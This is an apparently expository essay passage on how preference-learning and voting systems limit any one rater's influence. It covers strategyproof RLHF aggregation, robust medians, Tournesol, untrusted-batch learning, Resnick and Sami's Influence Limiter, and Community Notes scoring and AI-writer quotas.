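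The damage can be much worse than that. In a version of their proof with eleven raters, ten value answer A at 0.1 each, and the eleventh values only answer B, at 0.01. B also has a lot of a third feature that no rater cares about. When the eleventh rater labels as if only that feature mattered, B's apparent value rises to just above 1, and B wins. The group gets a total value of 0.01, all of it going to the eleventh rater, instead of the 1 that A would have provided, a loss of 99 percent.

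This attack works because each honest rater has only a weak preference and the dishonest one can claim a strong preference. If the developer limited every rater's weights to a total length of 0.1, the eleventh rater could add only about 0.1 to B's score, and A would win easily. But the limit would also understate the preferences of raters who really feel strongly, and it wouldn't make the method strategyproof.

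Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible value in the worst case. More data doesn't raise this limit.

The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Under this theorem, when there are three or more possible outcomes, the only strategyproof voting rules are those that always follow one fixed voter and those that only choose between two fixed options. A later extension allows random mixtures of the two kinds. If ten raters each have a different favourite answer worth 1 to them, share a second choice worth almost 1, and see almost no value in anything else, the shared second choice has a total value of nearly 10. Following any one rater gives that rater's favourite, with a total value of about 1. A rule restricted to two fixed answers does no better if neither is the shared choice.

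Random dictatorship also achieves only a tenth of the possible value here, and the fraction falls further as more raters join. It is still the main example in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), which characterises strategyproof rules for people who report their weights directly. The paper does not address how to estimate weights from noisy labels.

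### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the worst case by adding an assumption and accepting a small incentive to lie. Their algorithm is called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's actual choices most probable. It has five steps:

1. Fit the MLE for each rater, using only that rater's comparisons.
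2. Draw a confidence region around each fit that very probably contains the weights behind the rater's labels. Its radius shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), apart from a logarithmic term.
3. Pick one point from each rater's region and take the median of each weight. Doing this for every possible choice of points gives a set of plausible medians.
4. Score each policy by its value under the least favourable median in that set.
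5. Return the policy with the highest score.

Suppose three raters have fitted weights of (1.0, −0.5), (0.4, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.3) on two features. The coordinate-wise median is (0.4, 0.3), and it doesn't change if the first rater exaggerates to (10, −5). If each weight is uncertain by 0.1, the median for the second feature could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4, so the policy favours that feature. If the uncertainty is 0.4, the median could be anything from −0.1 to 0.7, and the pessimistic choice is to leave the feature neutral.

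The algorithm comes with two guarantees, each holding with high probability. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they are

gain from lying ≤ κ√(d/n)

loss of average value ≤ √(d/k) + κ*k√(d/n).

Here κ measures how poorly the rater's comparisons cover all the policies the developer might choose, and κ* measures how poorly they cover the best policy only. Coverage of every policy matters for honesty because a lie could lead the algorithm to choose almost any of them. To halve the bound on the gain from lying, the developer needs four times as many labels from each rater.

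The bound on lost value is smallest when a few raters each label a great deal. With 100,000 labels in total and all the constants set to one, the optimum is about 10 raters giving 10,000 labels each, whereas in the earlier analysis of label ceilings it was hundreds of raters. This preference for few raters may come from the proof rather than the algorithm, because the factor k remains even when all raters have identical preferences, and the known lower limit for any method is only of order √(d/n).

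The added assumption is that the policies' average feature values fill a box, so the developer can set each feature high or low independently of the others. Each feature's setting then depends only on the sign of its median weight, so the raters in effect hold a separate majority vote on each feature, and nobody gains by voting against their own view. The theorem's worst case violates this assumption, because giving one answer more often means giving the others less often.

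Real features often conflict too, since a reply can't be both very short and very thorough. Answers A and B from the two-rater example don't fill a box. If three raters with weights (1, 0.4), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.2) judge them, the medians are 0.5 and 0.4, which favour A. The first rater slightly prefers B and can make it win by claiming to dislike the second feature, which lowers that feature's median to 0.2. The median is therefore no longer strategyproof, although a rater who lies can still move it only as far as the next rater's weight.

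The guarantee also assumes the comparisons are fixed, so it doesn't cover raters who gain influence by choosing what to compare, a risk that *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also raises. The original paper on the algorithm has proofs but no experiments, so it is unknown how much more honest the algorithm would make real raters.

### What a median leaves out

The bound on lost value assumes that the median of many raters' weights approaches their average. This is right if opinions are spread symmetrically but can be badly wrong otherwise. Suppose 70 percent of raters mildly dislike a feature, with a weight of −0.1, and 30 percent strongly want it, with a weight of 1. The average weight is +0.23, so including the feature would raise total value. But the median is −0.1, so the algorithm leaves it out, and adding more raters won't change that. This could easily happen with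 an accessibility feature that a minority depends on and the majority finds slightly annoying.

The median resists exaggeration because it ignores intensity. It discounts a strong rating whether the rater badly needs something or only pretends to, since the rating looks the same in both cases.

When the question has a right answer, a median can also waste the best rater's knowledge. If one rater always gives the true probability of 90 percent and two others always say 60, the median stays at 60. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proves more generally that, even if every rater is honest, the gap between the median's average loss per round and the most accurate rater's need not shrink towards zero, because the median never shifts full weight to that rater.

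Some evidence favours medians for ordinary survey data. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) trained models on labels built from answers on ordered scales, in the style of the World Values Survey. At the same level of privacy protection, labels based on the median answer gave equal or lower errors than labels based on the mean, and labels based on the most common answer did much worse. The comparison may favour the median because the score was a form of absolute error, which the median minimises.

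### Lipschitz resilience

A median offers no protection when only one person has voted, because its high breakdown point helps only when attackers are a minority of the voters. On a platform with millions of videos, a malicious user can look for one that nobody else has scored and set its median alone.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, ask for a different guarantee, which they call L-Lipschitz resilience: removing any one voter changes the score of any item by at most L. It follows that F malicious voters can't move a score by more than F × L, even if they are the only voters. Neither the mean nor the median meets this condition. Their replacement, the quadratically regularised median, is the value of z that minimises

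z²/(2L) + |z − x₁| + |z − x₂| + … + |z − xₙ|,

where the x's are the votes. The squared term pulls the score towards zero, the default for an item without votes. Every vote pulls with the same force, however extreme it is. Starting from zero, the score therefore moves by L for each vote on one side in excess of those on the other, and stops if it reaches the votes it is moving towards.

| Votes on one item | Mean | Median | Regularised median, L = 0.1 |
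|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attacker at 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 5 honest voters at 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 7 honest voters at 1, 3 attackers at −100 | −29.3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 20 honest voters at 1, 3 attackers at −100 | −12.2 | 1 | 1 |

The second row shows the information loss. Five honest people agree completely, but the rule outputs only half the score they report. The score reaches 1 only when ten such people agree.

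### Voters who use different scales

Most voters score only a few items, and one person's 6 may be another's 9. Allouah and colleagues give an example with four items whose true scores are −2, −1, 1 and 2. One voter scores the first three as −3, −2 and 0. Another scores the last three as 0, 4 and 6. The two voters agree about the true scores, but the first has subtracted 1 from each and the second has doubled each and added 2.

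After each voter's scores are stretched to run from 0 to 1, the two voters still seem to disagree about both of the items they share. The first voter's scores become 0, ⅓ and 1, and the second's become 0, ⅔ and 1. But the gap between the shared items is now ⅔ for each voter, so their scales differ only by a shift. Adding ⅓ to all the second voter's scores makes the two agree, and the items come out at 0, ⅓, 1 and 1⅓, which are the true scores evenly rescaled.

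Allouah and colleagues' algorithm, Mehestan, does this for everyone at once. It compares each voter with every other voter who scored some of the same items, and each comparison counts as a vote on how much to stretch and then shift the first voter's scores. An attacker could try to distort other people's scales this way, so Mehestan combines these votes with another resilient rule, which cuts off extreme suggestions. This rule allows a wider range as more voters take part, until it becomes an ordinary mean. Finally, Mehestan takes the regularised median for each item. Every stage uses a limit of L/7 so that one voter's total effect is at most L.

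The price is participation. Mehestan is certain to recover a unanimous opinion once each item has more than

(8/L) × (largest gap between true scores / smallest gap)²

voters. In the four-item example, the largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1, so with L = 0.1 the guarantee needs about 1,280 voters per item. Halving L doubles that number. The figure is sufficient but may not be necessary, and Allouah and colleagues leave open whether another algorithm could avoid the trade-off. They also conjecture that no Lipschitz-resilient rule can always recover the opinion of a mere majority.

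In simulations with 150 voters and 300 items, Mehestan recovered the true scores well once voters had scored enough items in common, while taking the plain median of each item's scores failed. With very few scores per voter, rescaling each voter separately and taking the median worked better, because Mehestan had too few voters it could compare. Setting L to 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest and helped a great deal against malicious voters. However, all the honest voters in these simulations had the same opinions and differed only in their scales.

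### Tournesol

The public website Tournesol has used a version of this method since September 2023. Its users compare pairs of YouTube videos and report which one they would recommend more widely. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes the site's software, which calculates how much to trust each account, assigns the account voting rights, fits scores to each user's comparisons, puts the scores on a common scale, combines them and converts the result to a number between −100 and 100.

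Tournesol sets L to 0.1, so one fully trusted user can move a video's combined score by no more than about 10 points on the displayed scale. Some limit of this kind is necessary because many users' rescaled scores were more than 30 standard deviations from the mean.

The site also replaces the median with the 20th percentile. With many voters, a video then needs support from roughly four fifths of the voting weight to score well. If half the users love a video and the other half hate it, its score mostly reflects the half who hate it. This protects minorities from content that only the majority likes, but it also lets a fifth of the voters keep a video's score low even if everyone else values it.

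By September 2024, over 10,000 users had made more than 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos. Each video appeared in about 11 comparisons on average, far fewer than Mehestan's guarantee requires. Hoang and colleagues therefore match everyone's scale to that of up to 100 very active, sufficiently trusted users. This makes the system faster and more accurate when data are sparse, but it gives a small group a special role in a system designed to spread influence.

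In simulations by Hoang and colleagues, looser limits gave more accurate scores when most users were trustworthy, and very tight limits left the scales almost uncorrected. Several active users said the live site had improved, but the researchers didn't survey users systematically, and there is no correct list of recommendable videos to check the results against.

### Finding hostile raters from their own labels

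Knowing which labels came from the same person is useful even if the developer never limits anyone's influence. Researchers call learning from data grouped this way "learning from untrusted batches", where a batch is one contributor's data. *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020) gives the example of crowdsourcing, where each honest user supplies too little data to learn from alone and some users may be malicious.

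Suppose honest raters choose the cautious reply 60 percent of the time and a tenth of all raters are hostile. If the labels are pooled without identities, the hostile raters can lower the estimate to 54 percent by always choosing the blunt reply. The number of labels each person gives does not change this.

If the developer knows which rater gave each label, it can see that some raters never chose the cautious reply. To avoid detection, hostile raters have to keep their averages within the range that chance could produce. If everyone gives 100 labels, honest raters' averages typically differ from 60 percent by about 5 points, and hostile raters who stay within 10 points of the truth can shift the overall average by only 1 point. With 1,000 labels each, chance produces less variation, and staying within the equivalent range limits the shift to about 0.3 points. More labels per rater make hiding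 harder, so a ceiling that kept only 100 of each person's 1,000 labels would make this kind of attack more effective.

In *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, Qiao and Valiant (2017) proved that if a fraction β of batches is bad and each batch has n samples, the lowest achievable error is proportional to β/√n, compared with β when nobody knows which samples belong together. Their algorithm reaches the β/√n limit, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of possible answers, and it tolerates fewer than one bad batch in 900.

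*Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) gives a practical method for limiting the effect of bad batches, where each batch is one rater's answers. With two possible answers, the median of the raters' averages would work well. With hundreds, an attacker can change many answers slightly, so that no single one looks odd. The algorithm searches for a group of answers whose combined frequency varies more between batches than chance would explain. It then deletes batches at random, favouring those furthest from the median for that group, and repeats the search until the remaining variation looks normal. Each deleted batch has at least a 95 percent chance of being bad, and the algorithm very probably keeps at least five sixths of the good batches. Its proven error is within a small logarithmic factor of the best possible when up to 40 percent of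 batches are bad.

In simulations with 200 possible answers and 1,000 samples per batch, the algorithm did nearly as well as one given a list of the bad batches. It still gave good estimates when 49 percent of the batches were bad, and it ran in a fraction of a second on a laptop.

These results assume that honest contributors are alike, which is reasonable for spelling mistakes or word frequencies but not for values. The theory allows contributors to differ slightly, but their differences then add an unavoidable error of about the same size, which extra labels don't reduce. If honest raters' true rates typically differ by 20 points, as in one of the earlier examples, a hostile rater can skew their labels considerably without standing out, and the algorithm may delete the labels of honest people with unusual views.

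### Tying a group's power to its size

The methods so far either let the majority decide or treat disagreement as a sign of error. In *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead want a model to give each answer about as often as people rank it first. If 51 percent of people prefer one answer and 49 percent the other, a policy trained only to maximise reward always gives the first. If 2 percent of people then switched to the second answer, a policy trained the same way would always give the second, while a proportional policy would still give the first 49 percent of the time.

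Random dictatorship would be exactly proportional, but pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to carry it out, because populations with different first choices can produce the same head-to-head results. Everyone who ranks an answer first will choose it in every comparison, so the share of such people can't exceed the lowest share the answer receives in any comparison. Kim and colleagues give each answer a probability proportional to that lowest share.

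For example, suppose 50 percent of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, another 30 percent rank them B, C, A, and 20 percent rank them C, B, A.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who rank it first | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Worst head-to-head result | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| How often the proportional rule gives it | 42% | 42% | 17% |
| How often a pure reward maximiser gives it | 0% | 100% | 0% |

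The group that wants C can gain by lying. If its members claim to prefer A to B, B's worst result falls to 30 percent and C's probability rises from 17 to 20 percent. No other lie would raise C's probability further. The lie happens to make the result exactly proportional.

In general, if a group makes up a share w of the population and its favourite's worst head-to-head result is u, manipulation can't raise the favourite's probability above

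u / (u + 1 − w), which is at most (1 + w)/2.

The simpler limit is weak for small groups, since even a group of 1 percent could in principle reach 50.5 percent. But that requires u to be close to 1, which means nearly everyone already prefers the answer to each alternative. If neither u nor w exceeds one half, the group can't get its favourite above 50 percent. The rule isn't strategyproof, and it limits whole groups instead of individual raters.

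Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can satisfy both proportionality and another common standard, that an answer which beats every other head-to-head should always win. They therefore add a setting, β, that moves a rule gradually from proportionality toward the other standard. The right setting surely depends on the question. Proportional answers seem sensible for matters of taste, but a chatbot shouldn't help with something dangerous 5 percent of the time because 5 percent of raters want it to.

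A test of the rule used film rankings from 1,297 people. With β at zero, people preferred the recommended film to a randomly chosen one 60 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for standard RLHF. But every film got at least about half of its proportional share on average, whereas standard RLHF gave some films nothing. When one group at a time lied as effectively as it could, its favourite gained an average of 5.5 percentage points under standard RLHF and less than 0.1 points under the new rule with β at 1.

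The results for language models are less clear. Kim and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on comparisons from another AI model that played two groups of raters. The rule with β at zero was slightly more proportional than direct preference optimisation, a common alternative to training a separate reward model, when the groups disagreed about the level of expertise. It was about as proportional when they disagreed about how informative an answer should be, and less proportional when they disagreed about style. Kim and colleagues tested manipulation only on the films.

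## Letting contributors earn influence through accuracy

A median gives a rater with a long record of good judgments the same influence as a newcomer. An organiser can instead give newcomers almost no influence and raise the limit as their record improves, much as accurate traders in a prediction market gain influence by winning money. The difficulty is finding out which judgments were good.

### The Influence Limiter

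Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), worked out this approach for recommender systems, which use other people's ratings to predict what someone will like. Sellers have an obvious motive to open fake accounts and praise their own products. The algorithm, called the Influence Limiter, protects one target person, or a group that gets identical recommendations:

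1. The system predicts how much the target will like an item.
2. A rater rates the item, which would normally move the prediction.
3. The system lets the prediction move only so far that the worst possible harm stays within the rater's credit.
4. When the target rates the item, the system works out how much the rater's change reduced or increased the error, and adjusts the credit by that amount.

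The credit is

credit = past net benefit + c/n,

where n is the number of fake accounts the system must withstand and c is the total damage the organiser will tolerate.

Suppose c is 1 and n is 1,000, so a newcomer starts with a credit of 0.001. The system gives a 0.5 probability that the target will like an article, and the newcomer's rating would raise it to 0.9. With a credit of 0.001, the rating moves the prediction only a thousandth of the way, to 0.5004. Squared error never exceeds 1, so this move can't add more than 0.001 to the error. If the target likes the article, the squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.2496 and the credit rises to 0.0014. If the target dislikes it, the credit falls to 0.0006.

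No account's net harm can exceed its starting allowance of c/n, so n accounts together can do at most c in harm. Resnick and Sami call a system (n, c)-robust if an attacker with up to n fake accounts can't cause more than c in immediate damage, summed over all items. The guarantee needs some mild assumptions about the attacker's strategy but none about how many raters are honest. The system also rewards honesty, because a rater who wants as much influence as possible should try to make the predictions accurate. A rater who repeats the current prediction doesn't change it, and so gains no influence.

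### What honest newcomers lose

An honest newcomer's ratings count for little at first, so the system discards much of the information in them. Resnick and Sami proved that the total information discarded from each honest rater, over all the items they ever rate, is at most of order log(n/c). The average loss per item therefore shrinks towards zero as the rater rates more items, whereas a fixed ceiling on a good forecaster's weight loses some information on every question.

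Because of the logarithm, extra protection has little downside. The table continues the example with a rater who is always right and always moves the prediction from 0.5 towards either 0.9 or 0.1.

| Fake accounts to withstand (c = 1) | Starting credit | ln(n/c) | Ratings needed for full influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 6.9 | 22 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 13.8 | 43 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.000000001 | 20.7 | 63 |

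This rater needs about 21 more ratings to withstand a thousand times as many accounts, because each rating increases their credit by nearly 40 percent while that credit is small.

A better algorithm can't avoid this loss. In *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems*, Resnick and Sami (2008) proved that any (n, c)-robust system must, in the worst case, discard information of order log(n/c) from each genuine rater. The proof relies on the fact that an informed newcomer at first looks the same as a lucky guesser. Suppose half of all items are good and an attacker's n accounts guess at random. After k items, about n/2ᵏ of those accounts still have perfect records, which is roughly one in 1,000 after ten items and one in a million after twenty. A system that limits the damage from these accounts must also limit the influence of an honest rater with the same record.

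If an attacker can open unlimited accounts and have them guess, some account will have a perfect record of any given length by chance. A system can withstand this only by ignoring everyone, so no useful recommender is robust against an unlimited number of accounts.

Yan and Van Roy (2018), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, reached a similar formula by another route. In the algorithms they favour, each prediction is in effect a mixture of what the honest data and the manipulated data would predict. As the target rates more products, the mixture shifts towards whichever source predicted those ratings better. If manipulators supply a share r of the data and the target has rated k products, then

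average distortion ≤ (1/k) × ln(1/(1 − r)).

If each user rates 21 products before getting recommendations, a system that would be right 80 percent of the time without manipulation stays right at least 75 percent of the time when 10 percent of the data is manipulated. An attacker with unlimited accounts can push the manipulated share towards 100 percent, which makes this bound on lost accuracy useless.

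### Damage that the guarantee doesn't count

The Influence Limiter caps only total damage, so it allows a large error on a single item. An account that has honestly earned a credit of 1 can use it all at once, turning a nearly perfect prediction into a nearly worthless one. That may not matter much for film recommendations, but if the item is the forecast behind a decision to license an AI model, dozens of earlier good forecasts do little to make up for the error.

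The algorithm also counts damage only at the moment of the rating. A false rating stays in the data and may distort later predictions. Resnick and Sami think this threat is worse than in a market because an attacker can easily predict how a known algorithm will respond.

Contributors can earn credit only after the outcome is known. If a false rating leads someone to skip a good film, that person never rates it and the system never records the harm. Someone forecasting AI developments in 2050 would have to wait decades for a score. Forecasters could build a record sooner on short-term questions, but someone who is good at predicting next month's benchmark results may not be good at predicting the distant future.

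Tastes also differ, so a rater who helps one user can mislead another. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* presents a protocol for users who repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. The protocol limits the damage each malicious or incompetent user can do, and this guarantee holds simultaneously for groups with incompatible preferences.

### How Community Notes raters earn a say

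Community Notes uses a rougher form of earned influence. Contributors on X write the notes, other contributors rate each one Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, and an algorithm decides which notes everyone sees. In 2022 Twitter, now X, made newcomers earn the right to write. They started with a Rating Impact score of zero, raised it by correctly identifying helpful and unhelpful notes, and could write once it reached five. They could lose that right if they repeatedly wrote notes that ended up Not Helpful. BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* reports that the company later extended the rule to existing contributors, saying the requirement had raised the average quality of notes.

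Raters must also qualify before their ratings fully count. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, an undated page from the programme's guide, gives the formula

rater helpfulness = (s − 10h) / t,

where t is the number of valid ratings, s is the number that matched the note's final status, and h is the number of extremely abusive notes the rater called helpful. The second round of scoring includes only people with at least 10 ratings and a score of at least 0.66. A person who matched 14 verdicts out of 20 scores 0.70 and qualifies, but endorsing one abusive note would cut that to 0.20. A rating is normally valid only if it came within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note's first verdict, so nobody can build a record by copying known results.

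The Influence Limiter scores raters against the target user's own later rating. Community Notes scores them against a verdict that the raters produce together, so people earn influence by agreeing with the eventual consensus, whether or not it is correct. Community Notes' limit on influence is also all or nothing rather than gradual.

### Discounting one-sided agreement

The scoring model tries to stop one political side from producing that consensus alone. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give its central formula:

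predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ.

Ratings count as 1, 0.5 or 0. The overall average is μ, the rater's generosity is iᵤ and the note's helpfulness is iₙ. The last term multiplies the rater's position by the note's position on an axis that the software estimates from past ratings. This axis usually corresponds to political orientation. To appear publicly, a note needs a helpfulness of about 0.40 and a position not too far from the centre.

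With the raters' values fixed, scoring a note amounts to fitting a straight line to its ratings, plotted against the raters' positions. The line's height at the centre is the note's helpfulness, and its slope is the note's position. Suppose the baseline rating (μ plus the rater's generosity) is 0.3, and many raters at −0.5 and +0.5 all rate the note Helpful. The line is flat and the helpfulness approaches 0.7. If only the raters at +0.5 rate it, many different lines fit. The software penalises height five times as heavily as slope, so it fits a steep line with a height of about 0.31, and the note fails however many raters on that side approve of it.

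The same penalty holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that it works like about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness:

helpfulness = average adjusted rating × k / (k + 9),

where k is the number of ratings and the adjustment removes the baseline and the political term. A note averaging 0.7 needs 12 ratings to reach 0.40, and one averaging 0.5 needs 36. This makes cheap manipulation harder, but the information loss is large. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that failed only the helpfulness test and found that a third would pass if they received enough further ratings of the same quality. Among the older ones, 44 percent got no more ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

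Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when its support is at least as strong and its opposition at least as weak as those of several notes X has already published. The rule caps the weight of each rating, and the note must still qualify after one more hostile rating of the maximum weight. Tested on 857,256 past notes, the rule published 75 percent of those that X had published and added 35,945 others. Raters X had asked at random judged the additions about as helpful as the notes that only X's system published. The rule's guarantee covers hostile ratings but doesn't limit coordinated support.

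### Manipulation by small groups

A rater's position on the political axis comes from their own past ratings, so a coordinated group can make itself look like people who usually disagree. Selvam and colleagues, whose team included X staff, simulated this on real data. Fewer than ten well-placed ratings could push up to 10.7 percent of notes with below-median scores past the threshold, and up to 32 percent of all notes below the threshold. No note scoring low enough to count as Not Helpful could pass with so few ratings.

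These figures apply to the core model and assume nobody else responds. X also looks for accounts that rate together, and it recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 percent of raters. After this research, X added a check that recalculates each note's score from ratings it requested from contributors, and holds back the note if the two scores differ too much. Attackers can't choose which notes they will be asked about, so if X asked one contributor in a hundred about each note, an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts.

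Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, studied how raters can suppress helpful notes. They ran X's published code on simulated communities of 10,750 raters, some of whom marked down notes they recognised as helpful. The helpfulness filter removed most of these bad raters when they were rare. When they made up about 12 percent of all raters, they shifted the consensus enough to pass the filter themselves, and the system stopped publishing helpful notes altogether, even though the bad raters did not coordinate.

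Bad raters who attacked only one side's notes had to make up about 20 percent of raters to suppress all of that side's helpful notes, and the other side's notes were unaffected. When raters were polarised and preferred certain kinds of note, as few as 5 percent could suppress nine tenths of the targets. In practice these shares are large numbers of people, since 12 percent of the 1.15 million raters in X's data is about 138,000 accounts. Disabling the whole system would therefore be much harder than promoting one vulnerable note. The simulation also left out real raters' motives. Still, it shows a weakness in any scheme that scores people against their own consensus, because the scores favour attackers once they make up a large enough share of raters.

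### Weighting raters by reliability

Once a rater passes the filter, the standard model treats their judgment of quality like anyone else's. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, replace the helpfulness term iₙ with ρᵤiₙ, where ρᵤ measures how closely a rater's judgments follow the quality of notes. Leaving out a final rescaling, they estimate it as

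ρᵤ = (sum of d × iₙ + λ) / (sum of iₙ² + λ),

or zero if that is negative. Here d is the rater's rating after removing the baseline and the political term, and λ pulls the estimate towards 1.

Suppose λ is 2, close to the value used in the tests, and the squared qualities of the notes a person rated add up to 10. If d matches each note's quality, ρᵤ is 1. If the ratings are unrelated to quality, ρᵤ is 0.17, and if they are the exact reverse of quality, it is 0. In the real data, 98 percent of raters had weights between 0.48 and 1.45, so the method gave very few people much extra influence.

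Goyal and colleagues' method rewards raters only for the part of their ratings that tracks quality. They found that trusting the raters whose behaviour the model predicts best favours extreme partisans, since someone who always backs their own side is easy to predict. How closely a person's ratings track quality appears to be a stable trait. Among people with at least 500 ratings, estimates of it from two random halves of their record had a correlation of 0.89.

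On 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, the method needed 26 to 40 percent fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy. However, accuracy was measured against each model's own later estimates, which could share that model's biases. In simulated data with known answers and 30 percent bad raters, the method reduced squared error from 0.194 to 0.143. When coordinated groups tried to suppress notes, the squared shift in the targeted notes' scores was 8 to 39 percent smaller than under the standard model.

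An account with no history has a ρᵤ of 1, whereas the Influence Limiter would give it almost no influence. The method therefore restrains persistent bad raters much better than it restrains disposable accounts. Goyal and colleagues also warn that a reputation score gives attackers something new to manipulate, and they don't claim the method is strategyproof.

### Quotas for AI note writers

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI models write notes while only people rate them. X opened this to the public in September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI writer qualifies to take part. Of its 50 most recent test notes, at least 95 percent must have working links and at least 98 percent must pass an abuse check. Another model also checks whether the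 notes address the post's claims without adding opinion.

After that, the writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is the number of Helpful notes minus Not Helpful notes, divided by the total number of its recent notes.

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

An AI writer with the average human's hit rate, about 1.4 percent, would get 5 notes a day. The quota is capped at five times the writer's recent daily output or 5 notes, whichever is higher. If eight of the writer's last ten notes to receive a verdict were Not Helpful, the quota drops to 2 a day. Influence therefore falls much faster than it rises, which limits the damage if a good writer suddenly starts producing bad notes.

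Earned quotas can still concentrate influence. The Community Writer, an AI system run by the Community Notes team, wrote 41 percent of proposed notes and 52 percent of published ones in June 2026. If it counts as one contributor, the effective number of contributors to published notes was at most 3.7. Its notes took only 22 percent of raters' effort, partly because it deletes notes that seem likely to fail. Human raters still decided which notes appeared, but the system's developers train it on what raters liked before, so it may also learn the raters' shared mistakes.

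An outside test suggests that the quality is real. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared 1,614 of its notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters near the political center scored the AI notes about 0.1 higher on the 0-to-1 scale, and raters at the extremes favored them by a smaller margin. Yet X published only 13 percent of the AI notes, compared with 18 percent of the human ones. The AI notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings, so the penalty on notes with few ratings probably explains much of the gap.

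### What can serve as the outcome for preference labels

When a rater compares two chatbot answers, usually nothing later shows whether the rater was right. Other ways to measure accuracy depend on which of Coyne's three roles the raters have. If they are extending the designers' own judgments, the designers can label some comparisons themselves, mix them in unannounced and score raters against those labels. If raters are providing evidence about a fact, a later check can sometimes settle it, such as running the code in an answer. If they represent the public, there is no outcome to score them against.

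When there is no outside check, a developer can score raters against one another. Peer prediction, a field that studies how to reward truthful reports that nobody can verify, uses this idea, and Goyal and colleagues describe their method as related. Such scoring can penalize raters for having a minority taste rather than for doing poor work. Suppose 70 percent of raters honestly prefer cautious replies and 30 percent prefer blunt ones. If the majority's choice counts as the right answer, a two-thirds accuracy cutoff removes the whole minority, and the remaining labels show unanimous support for caution.

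Goyal and colleagues' model would reduce this problem by fitting the main axis of disagreement before judging anyone's reliability. But they tested it on political notes, where one axis captures much of the disagreement. Preferences about chatbots may differ on tone, length, caution and much else. A rater whose tastes vary along an axis the model leaves out would look unreliable. Rewarding consistency alone would be worse, because it would reward someone who always picks the longer answer.

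Designers' checks avoid that mistake but need a lot of labels. Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its staff 63 percent of the time. A rater who agrees with the checks that often typically needs about 200 checked comparisons before their record is a thousand times more likely to have come from such a rater than from someone flipping a coin, and about 400 before it is a million times more likely. The 500 occasional raters in the earlier example gave only 40 labels each, so even if the developer checked every label, none of them would be likely to earn much influence.

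## Equal voice in AI-assisted deliberation and delegated voting

When a developer asks the public how a chatbot should behave, there is usually no outcome to score people against, so the natural alternative to earned influence is to give everyone an equal say. This is hard because a deliberation has several stages, and limiting influence at one stage doesn't limit it at the next. For example, eight people might each get the same time to speak, but a language model might then summarise the discussion with no limit on its own influence.

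### Speaking time

If one of eight people talks for half a meeting and the other seven share the rest equally, the effective number of speakers is 3.5. Human moderators try to prevent this imbalance, and some software is now designed to do the same. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which hosts small video discussions without a human moderator, has people queue to speak, ends each turn after a set time and prompts those who have said little. Meta used it in 2023 for a public forum on generative AI.

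Even with a limit on each turn, someone who rejoins the queue after every turn can talk far more than someone who speaks once. An organiser who wants equal time also needs a total allowance for each person, or a queue that favours whoever has spoken least. With equal allowances, eight people in a 48-minute discussion would get six minutes each. A nurse who has used medical AI for years would then get no more time than someone with nothing to add. Letting people give unused minutes to others would recover some of the information lost by cutting the nurse short.

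Equal speaking time doesn't guarantee equal influence. A participant can change everyone's mind in 30 seconds with a good argument or an invented statistic, and a time limit restricts both equally.

### Voting on statements in Polis

Polis, an open-source website for large consultations, replaces speech with short written statements. Participants submit statements and vote on other people's by choosing agree, disagree or pass. Nobody can reply to a statement, so a few people can't take over by arguing with everyone. The software then groups participants who vote alike and looks for statements that every group supports. One of its measures estimates the chance that a member of each group agrees as

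(agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

and multiplies the estimates together.

Suppose everyone votes in a group of 800 people and a group of 200. The first statement wins 90 percent of the large group and 30 percent of the small one, while the second wins 60 percent of both. The first has more support overall, 78 percent against 60 percent, but the second scores higher, 0.36 against 0.27, because the score is the product of the two groups' approval rates. Everyone has one vote per statement, yet on the second statement a vote from the small group moves the score four times as far as a vote from the large one. This protects a minority from being outvoted on everything, but it also gives people a reason to vote in ways that place them in the small group, a weakness that Community Notes shares.

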